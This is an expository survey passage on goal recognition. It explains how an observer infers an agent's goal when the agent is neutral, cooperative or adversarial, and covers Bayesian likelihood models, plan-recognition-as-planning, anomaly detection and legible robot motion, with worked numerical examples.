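# Goal recognition when the observed agent is cooperative, adversarial or neutral

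## Goal recognition and the relationship between agent and observer

Goal recognition is the task of inferring an agent's goal from its actions. The same action can suggest different goals depending on the agent's relationship to the observer. Suppose someone walking ahead of you in a park veers left just before the path forks. If she is a stranger, she is probably going left. If she is a friend leading the way, she may have veered early so that you would notice, in which case she is almost certainly going left. If she is your opponent in a game of tag, the swerve may well be a feint, which makes the right-hand path the better guess.

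The agent and the observer can each be a robot or a piece of software. *Goal Recognition over Imperfect Domain Models* (Pereira, 2020) lists crime prevention, elder care, education and traffic monitoring among the applications. *What's the Context?* (Masters and Vered, 2021), a survey of the assumptions that researchers in the field make, uses "actor" for the agent whose goal is in question and "observer" for the system that infers the goal. The observer runs an algorithm called a recogniser. An actor's stance towards being understood can be neutral, cooperative or adversarial. A neutral actor does not know that anyone is watching, or does not care. A cooperative actor chooses its actions partly to help the observer recognise its goal, while an adversarial actor chooses them partly to prevent this.

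### The recognition problem

Researchers have used the name "plan recognition" for several different problems. In *Plan, Activity, and Intent Recognition (PAIR)*, a tutorial for the AAAI artificial intelligence conference, Mirsky, Keren and Geib (2026) distinguish these problems by their output. Activity recognition labels stretches of noisy sensor data, such as the passes and throw-ins in a football video. Plan recognition reconstructs the full structure of the actor's plan, including steps not yet taken. Goal recognition identifies only the actor's ultimate goal.

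A goal recogniser needs a model of the environment, which Mirsky and colleagues write as a tuple ⟨S, I, A, T, G⟩: the possible states S, the possible starting states I, the actions A available in each state, a transition function T that gives the result of each action, and the candidate goals G. In the park, the states are positions, the actions are steps, and the candidate goals are the ends of the two paths. Older recognisers instead matched their observations against a plan library, a stored list of the ways to reach each goal. Either way, the recogniser can only choose among the goals it is given. If the walker is heading for a bench off to one side that is not on the list, the recogniser will still divide the probability between the two paths.

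The recogniser also needs prior probabilities, meaning how likely each goal was before the actor did anything. *A Formal Theory of Plan Recognition and its Implementation* (Kautz, 1991) gives the example of someone who gets a gun and then goes to a bank. Kautz's recogniser uses logic and selects the explanation with the fewest separate plans, which here is that the person is robbing the bank. But the person could be a hunter who needs to cash a cheque on the way to the woods, and hunters may be much more common than robbers. Kautz grants that a probabilistic approach has the advantage here, because it can give some plans more weight than others from the start.

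The last input is a sequence of observed actions or states, often with gaps. The output is a posterior, the probability of each goal given these observations.

### Bayes' rule with a stance

Masters and Vered found that every paper in their survey that gave probabilities for goals used reasoning of a Bayesian kind. Bayes' rule usually appears without any mention of the relationship between actor and observer. With the stance written in, it reads:

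P(goal | actions, stance) ∝ P(actions | goal, stance) × P(goal)

The upright bar means "given". The sign ∝ means "is proportional to": the observer works out the right-hand side for every candidate goal, then divides each result by their total so that the probabilities add up to one. The term P(actions | goal, stance) is the likelihood model, the observer's assumption about how probable the actions would be if the actor had that goal and that stance. This is where the stance enters. The prior P(goal) stays the same, on the assumption that knowing the stance tells the observer nothing about the goal by itself. (That assumption can fail. People who take trouble to avoid notice probably have a different mix of goals from people who do not, and the observer should then use a prior for each stance.)

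In the following example, which uses invented numbers, an actor has two possible goals, A and B, with equal priors, and takes one step towards A.

| Actor | Chance of the step if the goal is A | Chance of the step if the goal is B | Posterior for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Helper | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Misleader | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

For the neutral actor, the probability of goal A after a step towards A is 0.8 × 0.5 divided by (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5), which is 0.8. The helper avoids ambiguous steps, so the same step is stronger evidence for A. The misleader tends to set off in the wrong direction, so a step towards A is evidence for B.

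The stance in the formula is the observer's assumption, which may be wrong. Masters and Vered call an observer naive if it always believes that the actor is neutral. A naive observer watching the misleader uses the top row of the table and still assigns 0.8 to A, where the correct figure is 0.2. If the misleader takes a second step towards A with the same probabilities, independently of the first, the error grows. The naive observer now assigns 0.94 to A, while an observer with the right likelihood model assigns 0.06. An actor who wants to deceive can run the same calculation to predict what the observer will believe. Masters and Vered use the name "extended goal recognition" for systems that compute what an observer would probably believe about the goal instead of what the goal is.

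An observer who knows that the misleader in the table misleads four times out of five learns exactly as much from a step as it would from the neutral actor, but the step is evidence for the other goal. The misleader would reveal nothing only if the step were equally probable under both goals, which would leave the posterior at 0.5. This is roughly why a rational opponent randomises instead of always feinting.

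When the priors are unequal, the agent's stance can change which goal is most probable, even without deception. If A has a prior of 0.1, one step towards A by a neutral actor raises its probability to about 0.31, so B remains the better guess. The same step by a helper raises it to about 0.68, which makes A the better guess.

Many papers assume equal priors "without loss of generality". Masters and Vered complain that readers often cannot tell how the recogniser would handle unequal priors, or whether it updates its priors after each observation or keeps them fixed. This choice can change the result. Two steps from the neutral actor should give odds of 16 to 1 for A, a posterior of 0.94. A recogniser that updates its prior after the first step and then applies the likelihood of both steps together counts the first step twice and gets odds of 64 to 1.

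For neutral actors, recognisers commonly derive a likelihood such as 0.8 from how much worse the observed behaviour is than the best behaviour for each goal. When the actor is cooperative or adversarial, the observer must also account for what the actor thinks the observer will conclude.

### Keyhole, intended and obstructed recognition

The usual names for the three stances come from work on conversation with computers and are older than most of the methods. Kautz credits the terms "keyhole" and "intended" to work by Philip Cohen, Raymond Perrault and James Allen in 1981. *Beyond question answering* (Cohen, Perrault and Allen, 1982) starts from the observation that people who question a computer system expect it to respond to goals and plans they have not stated. A traveller who asks when the next train leaves probably also wants to know the platform. Such a speaker wants the hearer to recognise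 the goal, and will often phrase the question to make that easy. *Dialogue Systems*, a set of MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides, describes keyhole recognition as just watching an agent's normal actions, and intended recognition as the case where the agent is cooperative and acts in order to be understood.

Kautz divides recognition into two categories: intended recognition, where the observer can assume that the agent is deliberately arranging its activities to make its intentions clear, and keyhole recognition, where the observer cannot assume this. Read literally, these definitions leave no separate category for an agent who resists recognition, so a saboteur covering his tracks belongs in the same category as a pedestrian who is unaware of being observed.

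By January 1995, a third label, "obstructed" recognition, was in use alongside keyhole and intended recognition. *A Simplistic Approach to Keyhole Plan Recognition* (Waern and Stenborg, 1995) applies it to cases where the actor knows about the recognition process and actively obstructs it. Waern and Stenborg report that few people worked on such cases because researchers generally thought the actor gave away too little information and put constraints on the recogniser that were too hard to meet. They expected that recognisers for obstructed cases could be simpler than those for intended ones. A cooperative speaker supplies a great deal of information, but to use it the system must know something of the speaker's language and sometimes reason about what the speaker thinks the system can understand. This seems right for a recogniser that looks only for typical patterns of action, but less convincing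 for one that tries to anticipate a clever opponent, since it also has to reason about what the actor expects of it.

Geib and Goldman (2001), in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition for Hostile Agents*, addressed the neglected case of hostile agents, with computer intruders in mind. These agents are "actively hostile to the inference of their plans" and take actions that the observer never sees. Högberg and Kaati (2010), in *Weighted Unranked Tree Automata as a Framework for Plan Recognition*, also count it as obstructed recognition when actors carry out erroneous plans to confuse the observer. Masters and Vered call their third category "deceptive" and include both obscuring the real goal and implying a false one. Mirsky and colleagues call it "adversarial". Hiding actions and misleading the observer are different behaviours, and a recogniser that copes with missing actions may still be fooled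 by misleading ones.

### Where the definitions disagree

The first difficulty is the term "keyhole", which *Planning and plan recognition* defines by awareness alone. Recognition is intended when both sides believe that the observer is watching, and keyhole when the observer does not think that the actor believes this. It also describes a consequence of this distinction that other definitions omit. An actor who expects the observer to understand and respond may begin a plan it could not finish alone, like someone who stands in front of a closed door with both arms full. If the actor believes it is alone, the observer should consider only what the actor could do without help. The relationship can therefore affect the list of candidate goals as well as their likelihoods.

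Waern and Stenborg, Masters and Vered, and Mirsky and colleagues all use "keyhole" more broadly, to cover both actors who are unaware of the observer and actors who are aware but indifferent. Waern and Stenborg did so because they wanted software to learn which newsgroup articles interested a person by watching how that person read. Users of such software treat it as a tool, and they switch or abandon tasks without considering whether the computer should know.

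Their small study, which filmed two readers thinking aloud and then three reading silently, also shows how easily an observer can get the likelihoods wrong for an actor with nothing to hide. The researchers had assumed that spending a long time on an article meant the reader was interested. Several readers instead lingered because they could not tell whether the article was interesting, and in every case observed they decided it was not relevant to them.

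The broader definition seems better for inference. Unaware and indifferent actors both choose their actions for the task alone, so the same likelihood model works for both. The difference starts to matter if the observer acts on its conclusion. For example, if an indifferent actor's software starts hiding articles based on its clicks, the actor now has a reason to care what it clicks on.

The term "intended" is worse, because two of its uses are nearly opposite. In *Keyhole Adversarial Plan Recognition for Recognition of Suspicious and Anomalous Behavior*, Avrahami-Zilberbrand and Kaminka apply it to an adversary who may change its behaviour because it knows that someone is watching. They therefore use "intended adversarial plan recognition" for a game studied by Lisý and colleagues, in which the actor tries to prevent recognition. Waern and Stenborg would call the same situation obstructed.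 The word "intended" alone therefore doesn't tell a reader whether a recogniser is designed for an agent that helps it or one that resists it. In the two-goal example, these two assumptions give 0.95 and 0.2.

### Three questions that the labels run together

Most of the disagreement goes away if the observer asks separately whether the agent knows that someone is watching, whether it cares what the observer infers, and whether its goals conflict with the observer's.

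| Actor | Knows of the observer? | What it wants the observer to infer | Goals in conflict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian who has not noticed a driver | No | No preference | No |
| Newsgroup reader whose software records clicks | Yes | No preference | No |
| Friend leading the way | Yes | The real goal | No |
| Host arranging a surprise party for the observer | Yes | Anything but the real goal | No |
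| Thief unaware of a camera | No | Anything but the real goal | Yes |
| Footballer taking a penalty | Yes | Anything but the real goal | Yes |
| Driver determined to cross a narrow bridge first | Yes | The real goal | Yes |

The party host and the driver at the bridge are difficult cases for any scheme that equates opposition with concealment. The host wishes the observer well but lays false trails, so the stance is adversarial. The driver is competing with the oncoming car but wants the other driver to know this, so the stance is cooperative in the only sense that matters for inference.

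An actor's behaviour depends on whether it believes it is being observed, even if that belief is false. A burglar who suspects that a neighbour is at the window will take the less revealing route even if the neighbour is asleep. An observer therefore cannot conclude that the actor is neutral just because the observer is well hidden. Often the observer does not know the actor's stance and has to infer it along with the goal.

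Conflict of goals works differently from the other two. It gives an actor a motive for concealment, but that motive does not change the likelihoods if the actor believes it is unobserved. Avrahami-Zilberbrand and Kaminka define an adversary as an agent whose plans or goals oppose the observer's, but consider only adversaries who do not know or do not care that they are being watched. Their term "keyhole adversarial" recognition describes a thief on camera reasonably well, although it sounds contradictory if "keyhole" and "adversarial" are treated as mutually exclusive stances.

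Conflict does change how much harm a mistake can do. Attacks are rare, so an observer that always prefers the most probable explanation will tend to miss them. Avrahami-Zilberbrand and Kaminka instead rank explanations by expected loss, which is each explanation's probability multiplied by the observer's loss if it is true. In one of their examples, an odd sequence of Unix commands fits both a common plan and a rare one that would bring down the computer system. Suppose, with invented figures, that the common plan has a posterior probability of 0.97 and a loss of 1, and the attack has a posterior probability of 0.03 and a loss of 1,000. The expected losses are 0.97 and 30, so the observer ranks the attack first while still considering it improbable.

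## Agents that ignore the observer

An agent that ignores its observer is easier to interpret than one that helps or misleads, because the observer only has to judge how well the behaviour serves each candidate goal. A stranger crossing a park towards the left-hand exit has no reason to walk further than necessary. If her route so far would be a detour on the way to the right-hand exit, that is evidence that she isn't heading there. The strength of the evidence depends on the length of the detour and on how carefully she picks her routes.

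### Recognition as planning

A planner is a program that finds a sequence of actions leading from a starting state to a goal. An optimal plan minimises a chosen quantity, such as total time or distance. In *Plan Recognition as Planning*, Ramírez and Geffner (2009) used planners instead of a plan library. Their recogniser keeps a candidate goal if at least one optimal plan for it contains the observed actions in the order they were observed. The plan may include other actions in between, so the observations can have gaps.

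This rule is too strict for most real actors, since one wasted step can eliminate the real goal. Ramírez and Geffner (2010), in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, give the example of a walker on a grid with six possible destinations who takes a roundabout route to one of them. The walk fits no optimal plan for any of the six, so the 2009 recogniser would reject them all. The 2010 recogniser gives each goal a probability instead. For a goal G and observations O, it works as follows:

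1. Find the cheapest plan that reaches G and includes the observed actions in order. Its cost is c(G, O).
2. Find the cheapest plan that reaches G but leaves out at least one of the observed actions or changes their order. Its cost is c(G, not O).
3. Subtract the second cost from the first to get the cost difference, Δ.
4. Convert the difference into a likelihood: P(O | G) = 1 / (1 + e^(βΔ)).
5. Apply Bayes' rule to get the posterior for G.

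The fourth step assumes that the probability of following a plan falls exponentially as its cost rises, which is known as a Boltzmann distribution. The positive number β sets how strongly the observer expects the actor to prefer low-cost plans. With a large β, even a small detour is strong evidence against a goal.

An ordinary planner can do the first two steps if the observer adds a marker for each observed action. A marker switches on only when its action follows the previous observed action. The planner then solves the problem twice for each goal, once requiring the last marker to be on and once requiring it to be off.

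In the grid example, straight moves have length 1 and diagonal moves have length √2. After six moves, the shortest route to destination A that fits the observations has length about 11.2, and the shortest that does not has length about 8.1, a difference of 3.2 before rounding. For destination C, the difference is only 0.8. With β set to 1, the likelihoods are about 0.04 for A and 0.30 for C, so C is more than seven times as probable as A if their priors were equal. The walker is going to E, which becomes clearly the most probable destination by the eleventh move.

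The formula compares only the best plan of each kind and ignores how many plans there are. Suppose a goal has four equally cheap plans and only one fits the observations. If the actor picks among them at random, the observations have a probability of one quarter, but the formula gives one half. Rosa, Honorio and colleagues (2026), in *Planning as Goal Recognition*, avoid this by sampling many plans and giving each a weight. Their likelihood is the share of the total weight for a goal that belongs to plans beginning with the observed actions, which in this example would be one quarter. (They use it to help planners search, by treating a partial plan as if it were someone's behaviour and asking whether it seems to be heading for the goal.)

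### A shortcut for paths

When the candidate goals are places, the calculation is much simpler. In *Cost-Based Goal Recognition for Path-Planning*, Masters and Sardina (2017) replaced the cost of the optimal path that doesn't fit the observations with the cost of the optimal path overall. They proved that this changes the cost difference only if every optimal path to the goal passes through the observed points, which never happened in their randomly generated tests.

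They then noticed that the best path through the observed points consists of the journey so far plus the best route from the current position. The journey so far costs the same whatever the goal, so it cannot affect which goal comes out ahead. Leaving it out gives:

cost difference = cost from current position to goal − cost from start to goal

Suppose two goals are each 10 steps from the start, and the actor is now 6 steps from the first and 9 from the second. The differences between the current and starting distances are −4 and −1. With equal priors and β = 1, each goal's weight is e^(−difference), which is about 54.6 for the first and 2.7 for the second. The posterior for the first goal is 54.6/57.3, or about 0.95.

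Ramírez and Geffner's likelihood gives a posterior of only 0.57 for differences of −4 and −1, because its curve flattens out when the differences are negative. Masters and Sardina found that this made the probabilities of different goals converge on long paths, and they fixed it by adding a large constant to every difference. Doing the same here brings the posterior back to 0.95.

When the whole journey is counted, less sensible behaviour can raise the recogniser's confidence, which seems the wrong way round. If the actor reached its current position in the minimum of four steps, and another equally short route to the first goal was available, the original differences are 0 and 3 and the posterior is 0.91. If it wandered and took eight steps, the differences are 4 and 7 and the posterior rises to 0.95. *Goal Recognition for Rational and Irrational Agents* (Masters and Sardina, 2019) proposes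 a formula that adjusts its confidence to how rational the actor seems.

The shortcut's main advantage is speed. On maps of connected rooms, with the first half of each path visible, it cut the average time per problem from 32.0 seconds to 2.4. An observer who knows the entrances and possible destinations can also calculate every probability in advance. Airport security staff could, for example, mark the area where a particular boarding gate becomes the most probable destination and watch only the people who enter it. The drawback is that the recogniser does not take into account how the actor reached its current position. Masters and Sardina exploit this in *Deceptive Path-Planning* to plan misleading routes.

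### Errors without any concealment

An actor's goal can be hard to identify even when the actor isn't hiding it, because several goals sometimes share a route. If the actor in the example had moved four steps closer to both goals, the differences would be equal and the observer would have learned nothing about which of the two it wanted. More computation cannot resolve this ambiguity, but the observer may be able to change the environment so that the routes separate earlier.

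Missing observations create the same ambiguity. *Landmark-Based Approaches for Goal Recognition as Planning* (Pereira, Oren and Meneguzzi, 2019) describes an actor stacking lettered blocks to spell RED, BED or SAD. The actor puts E on D, picks up R and places it on top. An observer who misses everything involving R sees only E on D, which could lead to either RED or BED. In a similar task with 20 possible words, Ramírez and Geffner's recogniser received a tenth of the actions, or about one action per plan. The real word was always among the most probable, but on average six words tied for most probable. With half the actions visible, about two words tied.

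If a sensor reports an action that never happened, a recogniser that has to fit every observation must add that false action to its plan for every goal. Pereira and colleagues instead look for landmarks, which are facts that must become true at some point in any successful plan. Their simplest recogniser scores each goal by the proportion of its landmarks that the actor has already achieved. It is much faster because it doesn't run a planner repeatedly, and it handles false readings better because it never has to fit them into a plan.

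The observer can also plan badly. Ramírez and Geffner repeated the 20-word test with a fast planner that stops at the first plan it finds. The real word was never among the most probable when a tenth of the actions were visible, and it was among them in only 73% of problems when every action was visible. The actors were following optimal plans, so the mistakes came entirely from the observer's cost estimates.

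The hardest case is an actor that plans badly or has preferences the observer doesn't know about. The Boltzmann assumption treats departures from the best plan as random noise, but people's departures often follow a pattern. For example, people take the same scenic route every day, or make the same mistake whenever they face the same problem. They can also pursue a plan that will never work, and a recogniser that considers only successful plans will misread their goal.

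An agent's goal can be harder to recognise when the agent acts efficiently. *Towards Computational Modeling of Human Goal Recognition* discusses experiments by Berkovitz in which people often identified a goal quickly from movements that were far from optimal, and took longer when the movements were optimal. A shortest path may stay close to several goals for most of its length.

### Learning the actor's habits

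One solution is to learn how the actor really behaves. *GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) gives the example of someone who walks from home either to a grocery shop in the northeast or to work in the southeast. She could reach the shop equally quickly by going north first or east first, but she always goes north first because she likes the park. When she sets off east, a recogniser that uses only distance rates both destinations equally likely. One trained on her earlier walks will infer that she is going to work.

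GRAIL learns a separate policy for each goal from recorded examples of actors pursuing it. Each policy predicts the next action from the current state. Given a new, partial path, GRAIL compares each policy's predictions with the observed actions and chooses the goal whose policy has the smallest average squared error. This step doesn't need a planner.

Elhadad and colleagues tried three ways of learning the policies. Behavioural cloning trains a policy to predict the recorded actions. An adversarial method trains the policy until a second model can no longer distinguish its behaviour from the recordings. A variant of this method also learns a reward function that would explain the recorded behaviour.

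The main comparison was with a recogniser that uses Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning, to learn good behaviour for each goal without data on the actor's habits. The actor moved through a small simulated grid, taking shortest paths in some tests and making pointless turns before each move in others. The table gives F1 scores, which combine false positives and missed cases into one number. A perfect recogniser scores 1.

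| Actor's behaviour | Goals | Path seen | Q-learning | GRAIL, cloning | GRAIL, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointless turns | 2 | 10% | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| Pointless turns | 6 | 10% | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| Pointless turns | 6 | 30% | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Shortest paths | 2 | 10% | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Shortest paths | 6 | 10% | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.58 |
| Shortest paths | 6 | 30% | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.92 |

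Learning from examples helped most when the actor behaved oddly and there were many goals. With two goals and little of the path visible, the Q-learning recogniser did slightly better. The small gaps mean little because scores varied a lot between runs. For example, the 0.83 in the first row has a standard deviation of 0.34.

The largest gain came in a version of the park example. All three kinds of GRAIL scored a perfect 1 after seeing between 20% and 40% of the path, while the Q-learning recogniser scored between 0.3 and 0.5. The simulated actor always went north first for one goal and east first for the other, so its first move revealed the goal to any recogniser that had learned the habit. The result shows that a habit can be very informative, but it is weaker evidence of how well the method would work on people, whose habits are less consistent.

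Learned recognisers also need examples labelled with the right goal, and these must come from an actor with the same stance as the observed agent. If someone starts choosing routes with the observer in mind, her old walks may not predict her new ones well. GRAIL must also train a new policy for each goal it might have to recognise. Its scores are not probabilities, so an observer can't simply combine them with priors or with how harmful a mistake would be.

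### Hostile agents that ignore the observer

A thief who doesn't know about the camera also chooses actions only to complete the theft, so the same methods apply. Ramírez and Geffner's tests included a simulated hacker with 15 possible goals. With a tenth of the hacker's actions visible, the real goal was always ranked most probable, alone or in a tie, and on average fewer than two goals had that rank. But the recogniser had a complete list of the possible attacks, which a real defender usually lacks.

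Avrahami-Zilberbrand and Kaminka distinguish suspicious behaviour recognition, which looks for known harmful plans such as leaving a suitcase in a crowd, from anomalous behaviour recognition. The latter uses a library of normal behaviour and raises an alarm when nothing in it matches what the agent does. This suits threats such as terrorist attacks on airports, where there are few past examples and no one can list every method in advance. However, there is no agreed way to measure how far behaviour is from normal, so it is hard to know how seriously to take an alarm.

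Most goal recognisers cannot indicate that none of their listed goals fits the agent's behaviour, because they always rank one highest, however badly it fits. The 2009 version of recognition as planning could return an empty list, but it would also have done so for any agent that took a slightly inefficient route.

Avrahami-Zilberbrand and Kaminka's system first checks quickly whether any plan in its library fits the observations, and reports an anomaly if none does. It then ranks the plans that fit by their expected cost to the observer, and reports suspicious behaviour if the highest expected cost reaches a set threshold. *Incorporating Observer Biases in Keyhole Plan Recognition (Efficiently!)* (Avrahami-Zilberbrand and Kaminka, 2007) introduced the ranking method.

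The anomaly detector was tested on paths taken from surveillance video. It learned a normal route from 100 copies of one person's walk, each with random errors added to imitate an imperfect tracking system. It divided the floor into slightly overlapping squares so that it would tolerate small deviations. With an overlap of 11 to 15 centimetres, it caught every walker who took a different route and raised no false alarms. With less overlap it flagged normal walkers, and with much more it began to miss abnormal ones. It also caught every U-turn within about two and a half seconds.

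Those results are for variations on a few recorded walks. On 164 normal paths from a commercial tracking system, the detector wrongly flagged an average of 2.4%. In an airport with 10,000 passengers a day, that rate would produce about 240 false alarms. The detector caught the only two real anomalies tested from the same data, a person who turned back and one who stood still for a long time.

The suspicious behaviour tests used simulations. In one, camera footage shows an airport passenger stop and bend down, but it is unclear whether she is putting down a suitcase or picking something up. The model assigns these explanations probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6. Abandoning a suitcase carries a loss of 10 for the observer and picking something up carries a loss of 0, so the expected losses are 4 and 0. The system therefore ranks the suitcase explanation first, although the other is more probable.

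In another simulation, the system added up expected costs over 20 observations to distinguish drivers who zigzagged between lanes from those who drove straight. A single lane change is harmless, but the cost builds up with repetition. With the threshold set at 50, the system caught all the dangerous drivers and wrongly flagged 1% of the safe ones.

Avrahami-Zilberbrand and Kaminka contrast their method with an earlier system for simulated air combat, which always chose the worst interpretation. If an opponent's turn could mean either fleeing or firing a missile, it chose the missile. They argue that weighting costs by probability lets an observer ignore a sufficiently unlikely threat. A threshold on expected cost does allow this, but ranking explanations by expected cost often does not. If the harmless explanation has zero cost, the harmful one ranks first however improbable it is, so abandoning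 a suitcase would be the top-ranked explanation for every passenger who bends down. Whether the system raises an alarm depends on the threshold. With a cost of 10 and a threshold of 5, it does so only if the probability of the harmful explanation is at least 0.5. If the cost were 1,000, a probability of 0.005 would be enough.

All of this assumes that the adversary behaves as if no one were watching. Avrahami-Zilberbrand and Kaminka point out that without this assumption, the observer has to consider that innocent behaviour may be an act. The system then has much more to compute, because it can no longer rule out a harmful plan when the passenger's behaviour looks normal.

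## Agents that move so as to make their goals clear

An agent will sometimes take a longer route on purpose so that observers can recognize its goal sooner. For example, a robot arm might reach for the right-hand cup of two side by side on a table. The shortest path to that cup begins almost exactly like the shortest path to the other, so for much of the reach a person watching can't tell which cup is the goal. If the hand swings out to the right at the start, the person knows almost at once.

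### Predictable and legible motion

Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, gave these two kinds of path separate names. Predictable motion is what an observer who already knows the goal would expect to see. Legible motion lets an observer who doesn't know the goal infer it quickly and confidently. In terms of probability:

- predictable motion maximises P(motion | goal)
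- legible motion maximises P(goal | motion)

Bayes' rule connects the two, but the second also depends on how likely the same motion would be if the robot had a different goal. The table uses invented numbers and equal priors.

| Start of the reach | Probability if the goal is the right cup | Probability if the goal is the left cup | Posterior for the right cup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight ahead | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.55 |
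| Swing to the right | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.91 |

A robot that wants the right cup is three times as likely to start straight ahead as to swing out, so the straight start is more predictable. But it is nearly as likely if the robot wants the left cup, and so it reveals very little. The swing is surprising under both goals and far more surprising under one of them. (The observer here still assumes that the robot is neutral.)

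The two properties coincide when efficient motion towards the real goal would make no sense for any other goal. A robot that can only be heading for one end of a corridor or the other makes its destination clear by driving there. The properties also coincide when a robot is reaching for the middle object of three in a row. Swinging to either side would suggest the wrong object, so the direct path is the most legible, even though it may not be very clear.

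### Scoring a path

To compare paths, Dragan and her colleagues average the posterior of the true goal over the whole movement and give early moments more weight:

legibility = Σ weight(t) × P(true goal | motion up to t) / Σ weight(t)

Here is an invented example with four steps.

| Step | Weight | Posterior, direct path | Posterior, curved path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.6 | 0.85 |
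| 3 | 2 | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The direct path scores (4 × 0.5 + 3 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.8 + 1 × 1) / 10 = 0.64, and the curved path scores 0.825. Both paths end in certainty because the hand has reached its goal. With equal weights the scores would be 0.725 and 0.875, so part of the curved path's advantage comes from giving more weight to early clarity.

The curved path takes more effort than the straight one. Suppose the cup is 60 cm away and the hand passes 10 cm to one side of the straight line at the halfway point. If we treat the curved path as two straight segments, it is about 63 cm long, or 5% longer. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, measure effort by adding up squared speed over the movement. By that measure, covering the longer path at a steady speed in the same time takes 11% more effort.

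The posteriors come from a model of an observer who expects efficient movement, and the calculation is the same as in Masters and Sardina's shortcut for paths. Both ignore the movement so far, so even a ridiculous detour doesn't count against any goal. If efficiency is measured by squared speed, the posterior for the right cup keeps rising no matter how far right the hand goes, so a robot that only maximised its score would swing wider and wider.

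Real observers would start to wonder whether the robot was broken or had a different goal. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore limited how inefficient the path could be and let the robot maximise legibility within that limit.

Another approach makes the degree of clarity adjustable. In *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models*, Shi, Grislain and colleagues (2025) generated a wide range of curves to each goal and ranked them by legibility. They then trained a diffusion model, a system that turns random noise into an output in many small steps, to produce a path for any requested rank from −1 (most ambiguous) to 1 (most legible). A second diffusion model converts the path into robot actions. On a flat two-block task, the method at its most legible setting scored 1.96 on a measure of distance from the wrong block. The best earlier method scored 1.97, and an ordinary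 diffusion model scored 1.54.

All of these tests were simulations without human observers, so they show that the setting controls the score, but not whether it controls what people infer. The score is based on the assumption that observers judge mainly by how close the robot is to each goal. A setting of zero is the middle of the ranking. The paper describes it as the most predictable path, which is true only if about equal numbers of training curves are more legible and more ambiguous than that path.

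### The first user studies

Dragan and her colleagues tested their distinction on 432 people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Participants watched videos in which a dot, a two-armed robot called HERB or a person moved towards one of two nearby targets along either a predictable or a legible path.

Some participants stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the target. They scored zero for a wrong answer, and more for a right answer the earlier they gave it. The average score was 6.75 for legible paths and 5.73 for predictable ones, compared with 2.5 for random guessing. The type of path had a statistically significant but small effect, explaining about 2% of the variation in scores.

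Other participants knew the target, imagined the path they expected, and rated how well the video matched it on a scale from 1 to 7. The predictable paths were rated 0.8 points higher overall, but for HERB they were rated no higher than the legible ones. Five more people were asked how they expected HERB to reach for the object, and each gave a different answer. One thought the large hand would have to avoid knocking over the other object, and another doubted that the robot could reach straight ahead as a person would. The planner was built on the assumption that everyone expected the shortest path.

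A second experiment, with 297 usable responses, varied the limit on how inefficient the dot's path could be. Legibility rose as the limit was relaxed, peaked at a moderate setting and then levelled off. The researchers had expected it to fall at the loosest setting, but it didn't fall significantly. However, many people watching the most exaggerated path answered either immediately or near the end, which suggested that the middle of the movement was confusing. In a follow-up with 90 people who saw only the first half, the moderate path produced more confident and accurate guesses than either extreme. The most exaggerated path also led more people to believe that the dot was heading for neither target.

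In her doctoral thesis, *Legible Robot Motion Planning* (2015), Dragan went on to test legible motion with people who worked alongside a robot. She reported that it led to better task performance, smoother collaboration and more trust and comfort. But the benefit doesn't appear in every task. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 60 people supervised a robot arm putting coloured shapes into matching holes, and grabbed the arm when they thought it was about to make a mistake. Legible motion did not significantly improve their judgement of when to step in.

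The robot's competence mattered more. People failed to correct 11% of upcoming mistakes when the robot usually failed, but only 3% when it usually succeeded. With only ten people in each combination of competence and motion type, the study could easily have missed a modest effect of legibility. The task may also have suited legible motion poorly, since half of the planned mistakes were near misses around the correct hole. Exaggerating the direction of a reach helps people tell one hole from another, but probably does little to reveal a near miss.

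### What the robot must know about its observer

To move legibly, a robot has to predict what an observer will conclude about it. Persiani and Hellström (2026), in *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, call this second-order theory of mind, because the robot needs a model of the observer's model of the robot. Suppose a delivery robot knows that the direct corridor to the kitchen is blocked and sets off the other way. This route is efficient, but someone who believes the corridor is open will probably conclude that the robot is going somewhere else. The robot should therefore score its plan using the person's beliefs about the building, even where it knows they are false. If the robot's beliefs and the person's differ too much, Persiani and Hellström suggest that the robot may have to explain itself first.

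They also extended legibility from paths to plans made up of separate actions, using ordinary planners. More legible plans were generally less efficient, and some planning problems left much more room for legibility than others.

The available models of human observers are only moderately accurate. Wallkotter, Chetouani and Castellano (2022), in *A new approach to evaluating legibility*, filmed a robot arm making eight different reaches towards three objects. They showed 640 people the first quarter, half, three quarters and then all of a reach, and asked each time which object the robot was reaching for. They then correlated ten published legibility measures with the proportion of correct guesses. For most measures, the strength of the correlation was around 0.5, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The clear exception was a measure that uses people's guesses as an input, so computing it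 takes as much work as running the experiment.

Some of the error comes from viewpoint. Someone standing behind the robot easily sees its hand swing to the right, while someone on its right sees the hand come slightly closer. In a second experiment with 102 people and a simulated arm, the angle of view changed how often people guessed correctly. Eight of the ten measures gave a movement the same score from every angle. Of the other two, one relied on human guesses and the other projected the path onto the observer's field of view before scoring it. The experiment used only two movements, so it shows that viewpoint matters but not which measure handles it best.

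Several planners now account for what the observer can see. The planner in *Legibot* (2024) calculates legibility only from the parts of the path within the person's field of view, and favours paths that keep the robot in view. The planner in *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (2026) handles several observers at once, since a path that is clear to one may be obscure to another. Researchers usually write models of the observer by hand, but *SLOT-V* (2022) proposes learning them from data.

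### Choosing what to reveal

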